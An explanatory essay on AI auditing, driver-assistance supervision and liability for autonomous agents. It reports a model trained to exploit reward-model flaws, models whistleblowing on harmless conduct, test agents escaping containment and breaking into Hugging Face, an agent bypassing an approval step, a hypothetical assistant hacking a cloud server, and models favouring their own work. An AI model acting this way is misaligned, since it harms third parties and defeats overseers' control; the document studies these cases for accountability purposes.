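AI developers and outside researchers also do what they call audits of AI models, looking for harmful behaviour or unintended goals. Unlike the entries in a ledger, the conversations a model can have are unlimited, so nobody can test them all. These auditors usually don't sign an opinion that a regulator could ban them for.

OpenAI's CriticGPT was an early attempt to help people check AI models' work. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024) asked people to insert mistakes into code written by ChatGPT and describe them as a reviewer would. They then trained a version of GPT-4 on these examples to criticise code. CriticGPT caught more mistakes than hired human reviewers, but it also reported mistakes that weren't there. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many real mistakes as it did alone, with fewer false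 alarms. Current models are far more capable, but people who review their criticism still have to separate real problems from imaginary ones.

Identifying a model's objective is harder than finding a bug in a page of code. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), mostly at Anthropic, deliberately gave a model an unwanted objective and asked four teams to find it.

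The aim concerned reward models, programs that grade a language model's answers during training. The researchers trained the model on documents about invented flaws in these graders, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of those flaws. The model also began to exploit flaws that it had only encountered in the documents. It seemed to have learned the general aim of getting high grades, whether or not this helped the user.

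Three of the four teams discovered the aim, and all three could examine the model's internal activity and search its training data. The fourth could only send the model messages and read the answers, and it failed. With so few teams, differences in skill might explain part of the result, but access clearly matters. British law gives a company's auditor the right to see its books, while an outside auditor of an AI model often depends on whatever the developer agrees to provide.

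### What the auditing agents found

Anthropic then tried to automate the work. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), Bricken, Wang and colleagues described three agents and tested them on models with planted flaws.

| Agent | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Investigator | Find a model's hidden aim through an open-ended investigation | Succeeded in 13% of single investigations, and in 42% when another agent combined the findings of many |
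| Evaluator | Build a test for a behaviour that a person describes | 88% of its tests could distinguish the altered model from a normal one |
| Red-teamer | Hold many conversations and look for strange behaviour | Found 7 of 10 planted behaviours |

The agents did much better when somebody had told them what to look for. Repeating an open-ended investigation also helps. If each attempt independently had a 13 per cent chance of success, ten attempts would include at least one right answer 75 per cent of the time (1 − 0.87¹⁰ = 0.75), but somebody would then have to recognise it among ten reports that were all written confidently.

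These figures are from 2025, and today's models would probably do better on the same tests. The researchers could calculate the success rates only because they had planted the flaws themselves. When a company audits a new model, nobody knows how many flaws the model has.

Anthropic released a related tool, Petri, in October 2025, and anyone can use it. A person describes a situation in ordinary language, such as an employee discovering wrongdoing at work. One AI model plays the user and invents the emails and other material given to the target model. Another model then scores the conversation for signs of behaviour such as deception. In a first trial, Anthropic tested 14 models with 111 such descriptions. Running each description once per model takes 1,554 conversations, more than most teams could write and hold by hand.

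The trial had no known set of flaws, so it couldn't produce a success rate like those in the table. It did find that several models tried to report their imaginary employers for plainly harmless things, such as putting sugar in sweets. Anthropic suggested that the models were reacting more to how a story was told than to any actual harm.

People still choose the situations, decide what the scores should measure and read the conversations that score highest. They also have to judge whether a strange conversation reveals a real danger or just an unrealistic test. But if the scoring model gives a worrying conversation a low score, probably nobody will read it. Similarly, when a predictor is used as a guard, people probably won't see the cases it doesn't refer to them.

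### When the auditing aid needs an audit

The ledger tool scores every entry and displays the results, whereas an agent can choose what to examine. If an audit team asks an agent to check whether a retailer recorded its sales in the right year, the agent might choose which contracts to read, decide after forty that it has enough evidence, and write the conclusion. The FRC warns that an agent's understanding of the goal can drift during a long job, as the agent repeatedly shortens its instructions to fit in its limited working memory.

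An AI aid needs its own audit when it decides what to examine or when to stop, because a person can't find what it left out by checking what it displays. Anthropic's investigator and the model that plays the user in Petri both need such an audit, since they choose what to try next based on what the target model has just done. Neither books operations or moves money, but other people may rely on their results to release a model that does.

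Rechecking a few of the cases a tool has cleared is unlikely to find serious mistakes if they are rare. In the ledger example, the tool at the lower threshold clears 989,906 entries, five of them fraudulent. An auditor who rechecks 300 of these at random has only about a 0.15 per cent chance of finding a fraudulent one, since 300 × 5 / 989,906 ≈ 0.0015.

Planting errors is more informative. The firm could add 100 invented frauds to a copy of the ledger and count how many the tool flags. If it flags 95, its true catch rate for frauds of that kind is probably between 89 and 98 per cent. But auditors can plant only frauds they have thought of, so a tool could do very well on this test and still miss a new type of fraud. The success rates of Anthropic's agents have the same weakness.

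Firms might prefer to have a second AI model check the first. The FRC includes this among its suggestions, and says that even the same model can usefully review its own earlier work with different instructions. Recent results from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, suggest caution about AI review. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch tested six models on tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people.

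A reviewer with this preference might approve its own draft and reject an auditor's better version. If the auditor is tired and the model sounds confident, the worse version could end up in the file. A different company's model may not have the same preference, but a firm would need to test that before relying on it. A fixed rule, such as requiring that the figures in a table add up, avoids this problem but can only check what somebody has defined exactly.

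Models are also poor at judging which safety research is worth doing. For *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of safety proposals and asked which of each pair was better. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and the researchers estimated that people would score 77 per cent. Someone tossing a coin for all 92 pairs would do at least as well as the best model about one time in 25. Since this was the best of several models, luck may explain even more of its lead.

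Newer models haven't improved on that score. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November 2026, two newer models scored close to chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. Since GPT-6.2 Astra is one of the strongest public models, its result suggests that general ability doesn't automatically bring good judgement about safety research. The test is somewhat like the decision at the end of an audit, when someone has to judge whether the evidence is good enough. It doesn't measure how well models find fraud or hidden aims, which an auditor can often confirm once somebody points them out.

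People don't always agree on such decisions either, as the 77 per cent shows. Audit firms deal with this by having a second experienced auditor from outside the team review the most important judgements before the firm signs its opinion on a listed company. The second auditor can object. A developer could likewise ask someone who didn't run the audit to read the evidence and sign the decision before a model is released.

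## Driver assistance: who answers when a person supervises the machine

Unlike a navigation program, a driver-assistance system steers the car itself, without needing approval first. The person supervising it has to notice mistakes and take over, and may have two seconds to do so, far less time than an auditor has to check a doubtful ledger entry. Legally, the person supervising the system is usually still the driver.

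Engineers grade driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, the car steers and keeps its distance from the traffic ahead, but the driver must watch the road constantly. At Level 3, the car drives itself in some conditions, but a person must be ready to take over when alerted. A Level 4 car needs no help within a defined area. Tesla's Autopilot is a Level 2 system. Uber was developing a Level 4 system when one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. During testing, though, an employee had to watch the road as closely as a Level 2 driver.

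### Attention and takeover time

People are very poor at watching an automated system for failures, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report on the Tempe crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). They also get worse at it as the system improves. A driver who has to correct the steering every ten minutes has a reason to watch, but watching starts to seem pointless when the car hasn't made a mistake in six months.

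Drivers are slow to take over even when the car alerts them. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues combined 129 studies in 2019 and found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds, with longer times for people holding a phone or another device. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) tested 26 drivers in non-emergency takeovers in a simulator. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, with a median of about 4.6 seconds if they had been watching the road and 6.1 if they had been reading.

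At 45 miles an hour, a car travels about 54 metres in 2.7 seconds and 123 metres in 6.1 seconds. A warning that allows for the median time is too late for half of drivers. These figures also apply only when the car gives a warning. If its software misinterprets the road, it may not give one, and the driver has to notice the problem unaided.

### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crossing. A Volvo fitted with Uber's driving system was approaching at about 45 miles an hour, with safety driver Rafaela Vasquez behind the wheel.

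| Seconds before impact | The car | The safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Identifies an emergency and holds off braking for a second | |
| About 1 | | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | |
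| 0.02 | | Starts to steer |

Whenever the system changed its classification of Herzberg, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it couldn't work out that she was walking into the car's path. Its designers hadn't allowed for people walking across the road away from a pedestrian crossing. They had added the one-second delay because they feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently, and they relied on the driver to step in. But the car gave no alert when the delay began, only when it was less than four metres from Herzberg.

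The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. She was streaming a television show on her phone and had looked down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. Investigators who visited the site at night found it much brighter than Uber's video suggested. They estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, enough to prevent the crash.

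The board also found that Uber's poor safety management had contributed:

- Uber had switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking because the two systems' radars could interfere. In Volvo's simulations, the emergency braking avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations and cut the speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three.
- About five months earlier, Uber had gone from two employees in each car to one, which let it run more cars.
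- A camera faced the driver, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings. The checks they did make over 11 months had caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule.

NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt called the failures of both the system and the driver "symptoms of a deeper problem", according to Transport Topics' *NTSB Slams Uber Self-Driving Car Unit's Safety Culture*. Marc Green, writing on Visual Expert, was surprised that the board accepted the research on attention but still listed Uber's failings only as contributing factors. The board's job is to prevent accidents rather than assign blame, and American law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages, so its wording isn't a legal verdict.

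Maricopa County's prosecutors had worked with Uber before, so they passed the case to Yavapai County. In March 2019 the Yavapai County Attorney (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" on Uber's part and sent the rest of the case back. The office didn't explain its decision, according to the law firm Jones Day (2019). A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Meyer (2019) reported that Uber had settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona testing programme soon after the crash.

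### The moral crumple zone

The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues that the person nearest to an automated system can similarly protect the system and the company behind it. A **moral crumple zone** is a person who takes the blame for a system they barely control.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators made it much worse by shutting off pumps that were cooling the reactor. But the control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water, and the reading they relied on was misleading. Managers had also ignored weeks of trouble with a blocked filter. In early headlines, journalists blamed human error, meaning the operators' errors and not those of the people who designed the control room.

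Vasquez fits this description only partly. The operators at Three Mile Island were trying to fix the problem with bad information. Vasquez, however, had a clear view of the road, a working brake and three weeks of training, and she could have put her phone away. She deserved some of the blame, but Uber had given her a job that people are known to do badly. She worked alone at night on a loop she had already completed 73 times, and hardly anyone checked on her. The company already knew that other operators used their phones.

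Uber's later changes suggest how much control it had. It turned the Volvo's emergency braking back on, returned to two employees per car, and installed a camera that alerts the driver and a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds. Vasquez couldn't have made any of these changes. The court punished her for failing to supervise the car, but nobody was charged for failing to monitor her work.

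### Benavides v. Tesla

A civil court in Florida divided the blame in a similar case. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon and Dillon Angulo were standing beside it. The crash killed Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured Angulo, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

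In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 per cent responsible and McGee 67 per cent. McGee had already settled with the victims.

| | $ million |
|---|---|
| Compensation for the whole loss | 129.0 |
| Tesla's 33 per cent share | 42.6 |
| Punitive damages against Tesla | 200.0 |
| Total Tesla must pay | 242.6 |

Tesla's share of the compensation is $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Florida has largely abolished joint and several liability, so the victims can't collect McGee's share from Tesla.

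The victims' lawyers argued that the car should have blocked Autopilot on unsuitable roads, used a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and braked automatically for hazards outside the lane. They also argued that Tesla's warnings were inadequate and that the name "Autopilot" showed the company was willing to mislead people, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash case*. McGee testified that he had trusted the technology too much.

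The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues for Tesla in its *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). It says that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety features. It also says that everyone knows a driver who looks for a phone instead of at the road may kill someone, and that Tesla's warnings told drivers to stay attentive. The Chamber adds that no car sold in 2019 could have prevented the crash, that the three features weren't standard then, and that Florida law judges a product by what was possible when the company made it.

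The last argument is strongest for braking outside the lane, because a car that reacts to everything beside the road may brake unnecessarily and cause a crash behind it. It is much weaker for the other two features. After a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, the NTSB urged six manufacturers, including Tesla, to limit driver-assistance systems to suitable conditions and to get better at detecting inattentive drivers. Cadillac had been selling a system since 2017 that worked only on mapped highways and watched the driver with a camera. McGee might still have reached for his phone in such a car, but he would have known he was driving because the system would not have worked on that road.

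Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026. According to Electrek (2026), Tesla had objected to the jury hearing some of Elon Musk's public claims about Autopilot, and had earlier rejected a $60 million settlement. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. In July, the attorneys general of those three states asked the court to throw out the verdict or at least reduce the punitive damages (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) still listed the appeal as pending in August.

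The punitive damages look more vulnerable than the finding of fault. In 2025, a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages in a similar Autopilot case because the system met industry standards and Tesla had warned drivers. Florida also normally limits punitive damages to three times the compensation. Judge Bloom applied the limit to the whole $129 million, which would allow $387 million in punitive damages. Tesla's supporters would apply it only to Tesla's share of that amount, which would allow about $128 million and still leave Tesla owing about $170 million in total.

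### Drivers who accept the duty

McGee isn't a clear example of a moral crumple zone either, because he was controlling the car's speed when it crashed and the jury didn't put all the blame on him.

A more general reply to Elish is that drivers know what they are agreeing to. Tesla tells them to stay alert, and they can leave Autopilot off. Vasquez accepted the duty even more explicitly, since watching the road was her job. Anyone who takes on a duty and then ignores it should expect some blame, which is a good reason not to excuse Tesla drivers or Vasquez completely.

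But people can agree to a duty that they can't perform for long. Someone who promises to stay awake for three days may be sincere, but an employer who relies on that promise is still careless. Most drivers have never tried to watch a nearly perfect machine for hours, so they don't know how hard it is. They have even less reason to expect trouble if the product's name and its chief executive's claims suggest that the car can drive itself.

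The driver's consent also can't determine what a company owes to other people. McGee's acceptance of the warnings may limit what McGee could claim from Tesla, but it is a poor reason to deny compensation to Benavides Leon and Angulo, who were standing beside a parked car and hadn't agreed to any terms.

### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a minister can authorise a car as self-driving only if it can drive safely and legally without anyone watching the road in case they need to step in. The safety standard must be at least that of a careful and competent human driver. Each authorised car must have an authorised self-driving entity, a company that is responsible for how the car drives and has enough money to meet its obligations.

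Some authorised cars will still need a person, called the user-in-charge, who can take over. While the car drives itself, this person is immune from prosecution for how it drives, so they wouldn't be guilty of speeding if the car broke the limit. They are still responsible for things like insurance and making sure children wear seat belts.

The car can hand back control by issuing a "transition demand", which must give the person enough time to prepare. A first alert 0.2 seconds before a crash would be too late. The immunity ends when that time runs out, but the car must still be able to deal safely with someone who doesn't respond.

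Under an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the car's insurer pays for harm the car causes while driving itself, so a victim doesn't have to find the fault in the software. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. The regulator can fine the company or suspend its authorisation, and managers can face prosecution if the company hides safety information.

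Britain is introducing the Act in stages. In June 2025 the government brought pilots of self-driving taxi and bus services forward to spring 2026, but kept the second half of 2027 as its target for the full system. On that timetable, private drivers won't have the new immunity in 2026, and anyone using driver assistance on a British road is still legally the driver.

### Who has a reason to improve the design

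Suppose a carmaker sells 100,000 cars with Level 2 assistance. A camera that checks the driver's attention would cost $100 per car, or $10 million in total, and would prevent crashes that cause $20 million of harm to other people. The camera is worth fitting, but the liability rule determines whether the company saves money by fitting it.

| Rule | Liability the maker avoids with the camera | Does the camera pay for itself? |
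|---|---|---|
| The driver pays for everything | $0 | No |
| The maker pays a 33 per cent share | $6.6 million | No |
| The maker pays for the whole loss | $20 million | Yes |
| The maker pays as Tesla was ordered to | $37.6 million | Yes |

Making the driver pay gives the driver a reason to put the phone away, but it won't lead the company to install a camera unless buyers ask for one. Giving the company a 33 per cent share isn't enough in this example, because it pays the full cost of the camera and gets only a third of the benefit.

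The last row uses the ratio from Benavides, where Tesla's total bill was 1.88 times the whole loss. The Chamber of Commerce warns that such awards will make companies drop useful features, since Tesla might have avoided the lawsuit by selling a car with no driver assistance. That worry is reasonable if every victim sues and wins. If only half do, the company expects to pay $18.8 million, slightly less than the harm. But juries award punitive damages to punish bad conduct, so the amount would make up for the cases that victims lose or never bring only by coincidence.

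For authorised cars, the British rule gives the company the strongest reason to improve the design, because a serious fault could take its whole fleet off the road. It also doesn't weaken anyone's reason to pay attention, since the car must be safe without a person watching. But a company can avoid this responsibility by not applying for authorisation. It can sell a car that does nearly all the driving, call it driver assistance, and leave the driver to answer for any crash.

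The Act partly closes this gap by making it a crime to market an unauthorised car in a way that could make people think it drives itself. A British court might have to decide whether "Autopilot" does that. The law could go further by requiring attention cameras in every Level 2 car or, as the Florida jury did, making manufacturers share the cost of crashes caused by foreseeable inattention. Companies would then have less to gain from keeping a nearly self-driving car at Level 2.

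## Autonomous agents in American law: who pays for the harm

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They were apparently looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test, and they gained access to five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

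Unlike Uber's test car, these agents had no safety driver for a court to blame. OpenAI says it learned it had lost control of them only days later, when Hugging Face got in touch. If anyone pays for the harm, it will probably be a company. American law has several ways to make a company pay, but judges developed them before software could choose its own actions.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* claims that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about its safety practices. It also claims that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning it interferes with rights the whole community shares, as a factory does when it pollutes a river.

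Bonta alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from its models during experiments while assuring the public that it monitored those experiments constantly. He says the company ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the break-in that agents had escaped. OpenAI told state investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. Bonta also accuses the company of obstructing his investigation (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*).

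An OpenAI spokesperson responded that California seemed to be singling out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The first point is a weak defence to a nuisance claim, since a factory can't excuse its pollution by pointing to other factories. It would help more against a negligence claim, because courts treat an industry's usual practice as evidence of reasonable care.

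The case is at an early stage, and no court has decided whether the allegations are true. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. He is also asking for $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its company. If each of 80 incidents counts as one violation, the penalties would total $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500), a small sum for OpenAI. If the court instead counts one violation for each of a million Californians who relied on a misleading statement, the total would be $5 billion.

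None of this would be damages for Hugging Face, which would have to bring its own claim.

### What a victim has to prove

| Legal route | What the victim must prove |
|---|---|
| Negligence | The company was careless, and this caused a foreseeable type of harm |
| Product liability | The company supplied a defective product, and the defect caused the harm |
| Employer-style liability | Somebody working for the company did wrong in the course of the work |
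| Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities | The activity caused the harm, and it belongs to a class that courts consider abnormally dangerous |

Agents do things that nobody expected, so foreseeability is a common worry about applying negligence law to them. *Holding AI Accountable* (Lior, 2024) lists it among the main challenges. It may be less of an obstacle than it seems, because courts generally ask whether the type of harm was foreseeable and care much less about exactly how it happened. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, gives the example of a trading agent that steals from other people's accounts. The company using it may never have imagined theft, but it must have known that a trading agent could lose people money.

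Each new incident also makes the next one easier to foresee. IMDA describes a real agent that fixed a bug and needed the head of engineering to approve the change. He was off work in another time zone, so the agent bypassed the approval step. A developer that knows of such cases can't easily claim it never expected an agent to ignore a limit. That claim would be especially hard for OpenAI to make because, according to Bonta, it has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade.

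Negligence has a bigger problem when the company was careful. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk. Suppose good testing cuts an agent's chance of a serious accident from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 a year. Ten thousand such agents will still cause about ten serious accidents a year, and the victims will get nothing because the company took reasonable care. Many American courts also reject negligence claims from strangers who have lost only money, and an agent that works online is more likely to cost people money than to injure them.

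Under product liability, the victim has to identify a defect, which for a faulty design usually means showing that a safer design was available. A neural network has no single faulty part for an engineer to find, like a bad valve in a pump, and the victim would need the developer's training records even to suggest what the developer should have done differently.

The law is also unsettled on how far software counts as a product. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother's product liability claim against the chatbot company Character.AI to proceed where it concerned faults in the app's design. Florida has since sued OpenAI over ChatGPT for negligence and strict liability, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Unlike ChatGPT, which is on sale, the models that broke into Hugging Face were experimental, and it is hard to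 sue a company as a product's supplier if it hasn't supplied the product to anyone.

An employer pays for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it chose and trained them well. Lior considers this rule, *respondeat superior*, extremely apt for AI. The employer is liable if a delivery driver speeds to finish a round, but usually not if the driver leaves the route to rob a bank. OpenAI's agents look more like the speeding driver, because they were trying to do well on a test the company had given them.

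But the rule assumes that the worker has committed a legal wrong, which software can't do under current law. Courts would instead have to ask whether a person who did the same thing would have been liable. They would also have to decide who the employer is. For a clinic's booking agent, it could be the clinic, the patient whose instructions the agent follows, the company that built the system, or the company whose model the system uses.

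Soon after the break-in, *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) recommended the fourth route, which is to treat advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity. Under the usual American test, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it is uncommon and creates a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone is careful. Blasting with dynamite qualifies. Training the most powerful models is uncommon enough, but using an AI agent may not stay uncommon for much longer. Stolen data and a crashed website also don't obviously count as physical harm.

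The members of IMDA's working group disagreed about a similar rule from an 1868 English case, in which water from a burst reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine. Some thought the escaping water was a useful analogy for an agent that behaves unexpectedly, but others were wary of calling such agents dangerous things.

Laws against hacking may not help either. The main federal one lets victims sue only over intentional access to a computer, and OpenAI presumably didn't intend its agents to attack anyone. In 2020, a Singapore court faced a simpler version of this problem after a glitch led two trading programs to exchange cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. To decide whether one side had known about the mistake, the court looked at what its programmer knew when writing the program. That test works for programs that follow fixed rules, but nobody writes an AI agent's decisions in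 advance.

### Alice's assistant

IMDA's working group, more than 20 members of Singapore's legal community, tested the rules on a hypothetical case. Alice uses Company Y's personal assistant, an agent that can operate a browser. Her name, phone number and card details are in a document stored with cloud provider Z. She has told the assistant to ask her before doing anything sensitive or high-impact. One day she asks it to sign her up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight.

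At midnight Z was down for maintenance, so the assistant couldn't open the document. Its written reasoning shows that it recognised a high-impact decision, but Alice was asleep and the class was filling up, so it broke into Z's servers. The break-in prolonged the outage and exposed other customers' documents, which thieves used to steal some of those customers' identities.

Suppose Z loses $200,000 and the other customers lose $300,000. Under negligence, they would have to find somebody who was careless.

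| Possible defendant | What it might have done | Its likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Train the model to follow instructions and refuse illegal acts, and disclose where it fails | It did so as well as current methods allow |
| Maker of the browser tool | Block websites known to be harmful | The tool worked correctly |
| Company Y | Test the assistant and give users a way to approve its actions | It did both, and warned Alice that agents can act unexpectedly |
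| Alice | Tell the assistant to ask first, and watch it | She did tell it, and nobody buys an assistant in order to stay up and watch it |
| Z, for the other customers' losses | Keep its servers secure | It met industry standards |

Some of these answers might fail at trial. For example, an expert could show that Y's tests were too easy. Y could still argue that it owed no duty to Z or Z's customers because it had no dealings with them, or that a break-in is too remote a consequence of selling an assistant for daily errands.

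The assistant's written reasoning helps Alice, because it suggests that a clearer instruction would have made no difference. But this evidence is uncertain, since a model's stated reasons may not be the ones that produced its behaviour. If every defendant succeeds, Z and its customers bear the full $500,000.

Y's terms of use stated that Alice was responsible for everything the assistant did. Z and its customers never agreed to those terms, but a court might still consider the disclaimer when deciding what duty Y owed. The working group worried that if every company in the chain relied on disclaimers, the user would bear all the risk.

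### The same case under strict liability

The group also considered making a defined set of companies, such as the model developer and Y, jointly and severally liable without fault. Z and its customers could then collect the full $500,000 from either company. They would be paid before the two companies divided the cost, which would still require experts to argue about training data and test results.

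Under strict liability, a company that prevents accidents pays less over a year. If better testing cuts Y's accidents from ten to two a year, at $500,000 each, Y saves $4 million. Some members objected that strict liability would treat careful and careless companies alike, but that is true only of a single accident.

Their worry about users is more serious. If Alice can never lose anything, she has less reason to set sensible limits on the assistant. The law could deal with this by letting Y recover part of the cost from users who clearly misuse the agent.

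The harm an agent can cause online also has no obvious limit. A firm may refuse to sell an assistant for $20 a month if one accident could cost it $5 billion. The group considered limiting strict liability to high-risk uses or consumer products, capping the amount owed, or covering only people close to the agent's act. Under the last option, Z might recover its losses while the people whose documents it stored did not, although they had even less control over what happened.

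Most of the group still thought that existing law could deal with many cases. They disagreed about whether proving fault was exceptionally hard for agents or no harder than usual. They also discussed presuming that the company was at fault unless it could show otherwise, which would put the burden of proof on whoever holds the training records.

### Rules against blaming the machine

California took a smaller step with AB 316, a law in force since January 2026. A defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system can't argue in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. JD Supra's *California Eliminates the "Autonomous AI" Defense* stresses that the law doesn't create strict liability.

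If Alice's case happened in California, AB 316 would bar Y from defending itself by arguing that the assistant had decided on its own to break in. Y could still argue that it had tested the assistant properly or that the harm was unforeseeable. The law applies equally to the developer, Y and Alice, so it doesn't settle which of them should pay.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 Canadian case, Air Canada suggested that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The chatbot had told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. The airline then refused to pay because its actual policy, on another page of the same website, didn't allow this.

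According to Insure Your Agent's *Future Proof The Authority Stack*, a tribunal in British Columbia held that a business can't escape liability in this way. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the airline's website against another, and it awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages.

A German court reached a similar conclusion in June 2026, when it held Google liable for its AI search summaries. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the court rejected the defence that users can check the answers. The chatbot and the summaries were both tools in Karnofsky's sense, since they displayed an answer and a person decided what to do. A company can therefore be liable for a tool's advice even if the person who follows it could have checked it.

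Neither ruling binds an American court. The Canadian one came from a small-claims tribunal and concerned a customer whom the airline had invited to rely on its website. Hugging Face had no such relationship with OpenAI's agents, so its claim would be less like Moffatt's than the simple principle suggests.

### Agents as legal persons

If an agent were a legal person, a company could say the agent should pay. Idaho, North Dakota and Utah have passed laws that rule this out by denying legal personhood to AI. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also stop AI systems from owning property or running companies. American courts are unlikely to treat agents as persons in any case, according to *Agentic AI Part II* by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, which notes that an agent can't pay damages or appear in court.

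There is a reasonable argument for making AI agents legal persons. A legal person doesn't have to be conscious, and companies are legal persons largely because it is convenient. A customer can sue the firm without working out which employee made the mistake. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested considering a similar status for the most advanced robots, as "electronic persons" responsible for repairing the damage they cause. If the law required Alice's assistant to have a fund of $1 million, Z could claim its $200,000 from the fund and leave Y and the developer to argue about fault.

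Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that advanced AI systems able to own property and make contracts would have something to lose, and so a reason to cooperate with people instead of fighting them. Their argument depends on whether such systems would have lasting aims that property serves and would respond to incentives as people do.

Personhood adds little, at least for compensation. The money in the example comes from the compulsory fund, and a legislature could require Y to hold the same fund or buy insurance. Personhood would also give Y a new way to limit its losses. If the assistant did $5 million of damage, Y might argue that the victims could collect only the $1 million in the fund.

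A deposit could help when there is nobody to sue. Li's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* describes OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent that runs on its user's computer and can read email and run programs. If an anonymous user's copy empties a stranger's bank account, the victim may never find the user. In other cases, many agents may each do something harmless that causes a loss only when combined with what the others do.

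The law professor Eric Alston proposes bonds for such cases, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Alston on Bonded Penalties for AI Agents* (2026). An agent's owner would put up money in advance, and an automated system would deduct penalties from that money. This would work best where an agent needs permission to operate, such as on a payment network that could turn away agents without a bond, and less well for an agent that breaks into a server.

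### Damages for disasters that haven't happened

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, studies how American injury law could deter AI disasters. *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, October 2026) argues for making companies liable both for what their systems do and for catastrophic risks. His earlier work sets out how to do this.

The first step is strict liability. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* compares developing the most advanced AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. The second step deals with the bankruptcy problem, which makes a company indifferent to any harm beyond what it can pay. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil explains that no plausible insurance policy would cover an accident that killed a million people, so most of the damages would go unpaid.

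His solution is to charge for that risk earlier, through punitive damages when a company causes a smaller accident that it can afford:

punitive damages = expected harm that nobody could pay for ÷ probability of the smaller accident

Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, an expected loss of $100 million. The company and its insurers could pay at most $10 billion, so they expect to pay only $1 million, and the public would bear the other $99 million. Suppose the same weakness also has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a $5 million accident instead. A court hearing that case would award $5 million in ordinary damages and $99 million ÷ 0.1 = $990 million in punitive damages. Before releasing the model, the company would then expect to pay for nearly the whole risk.

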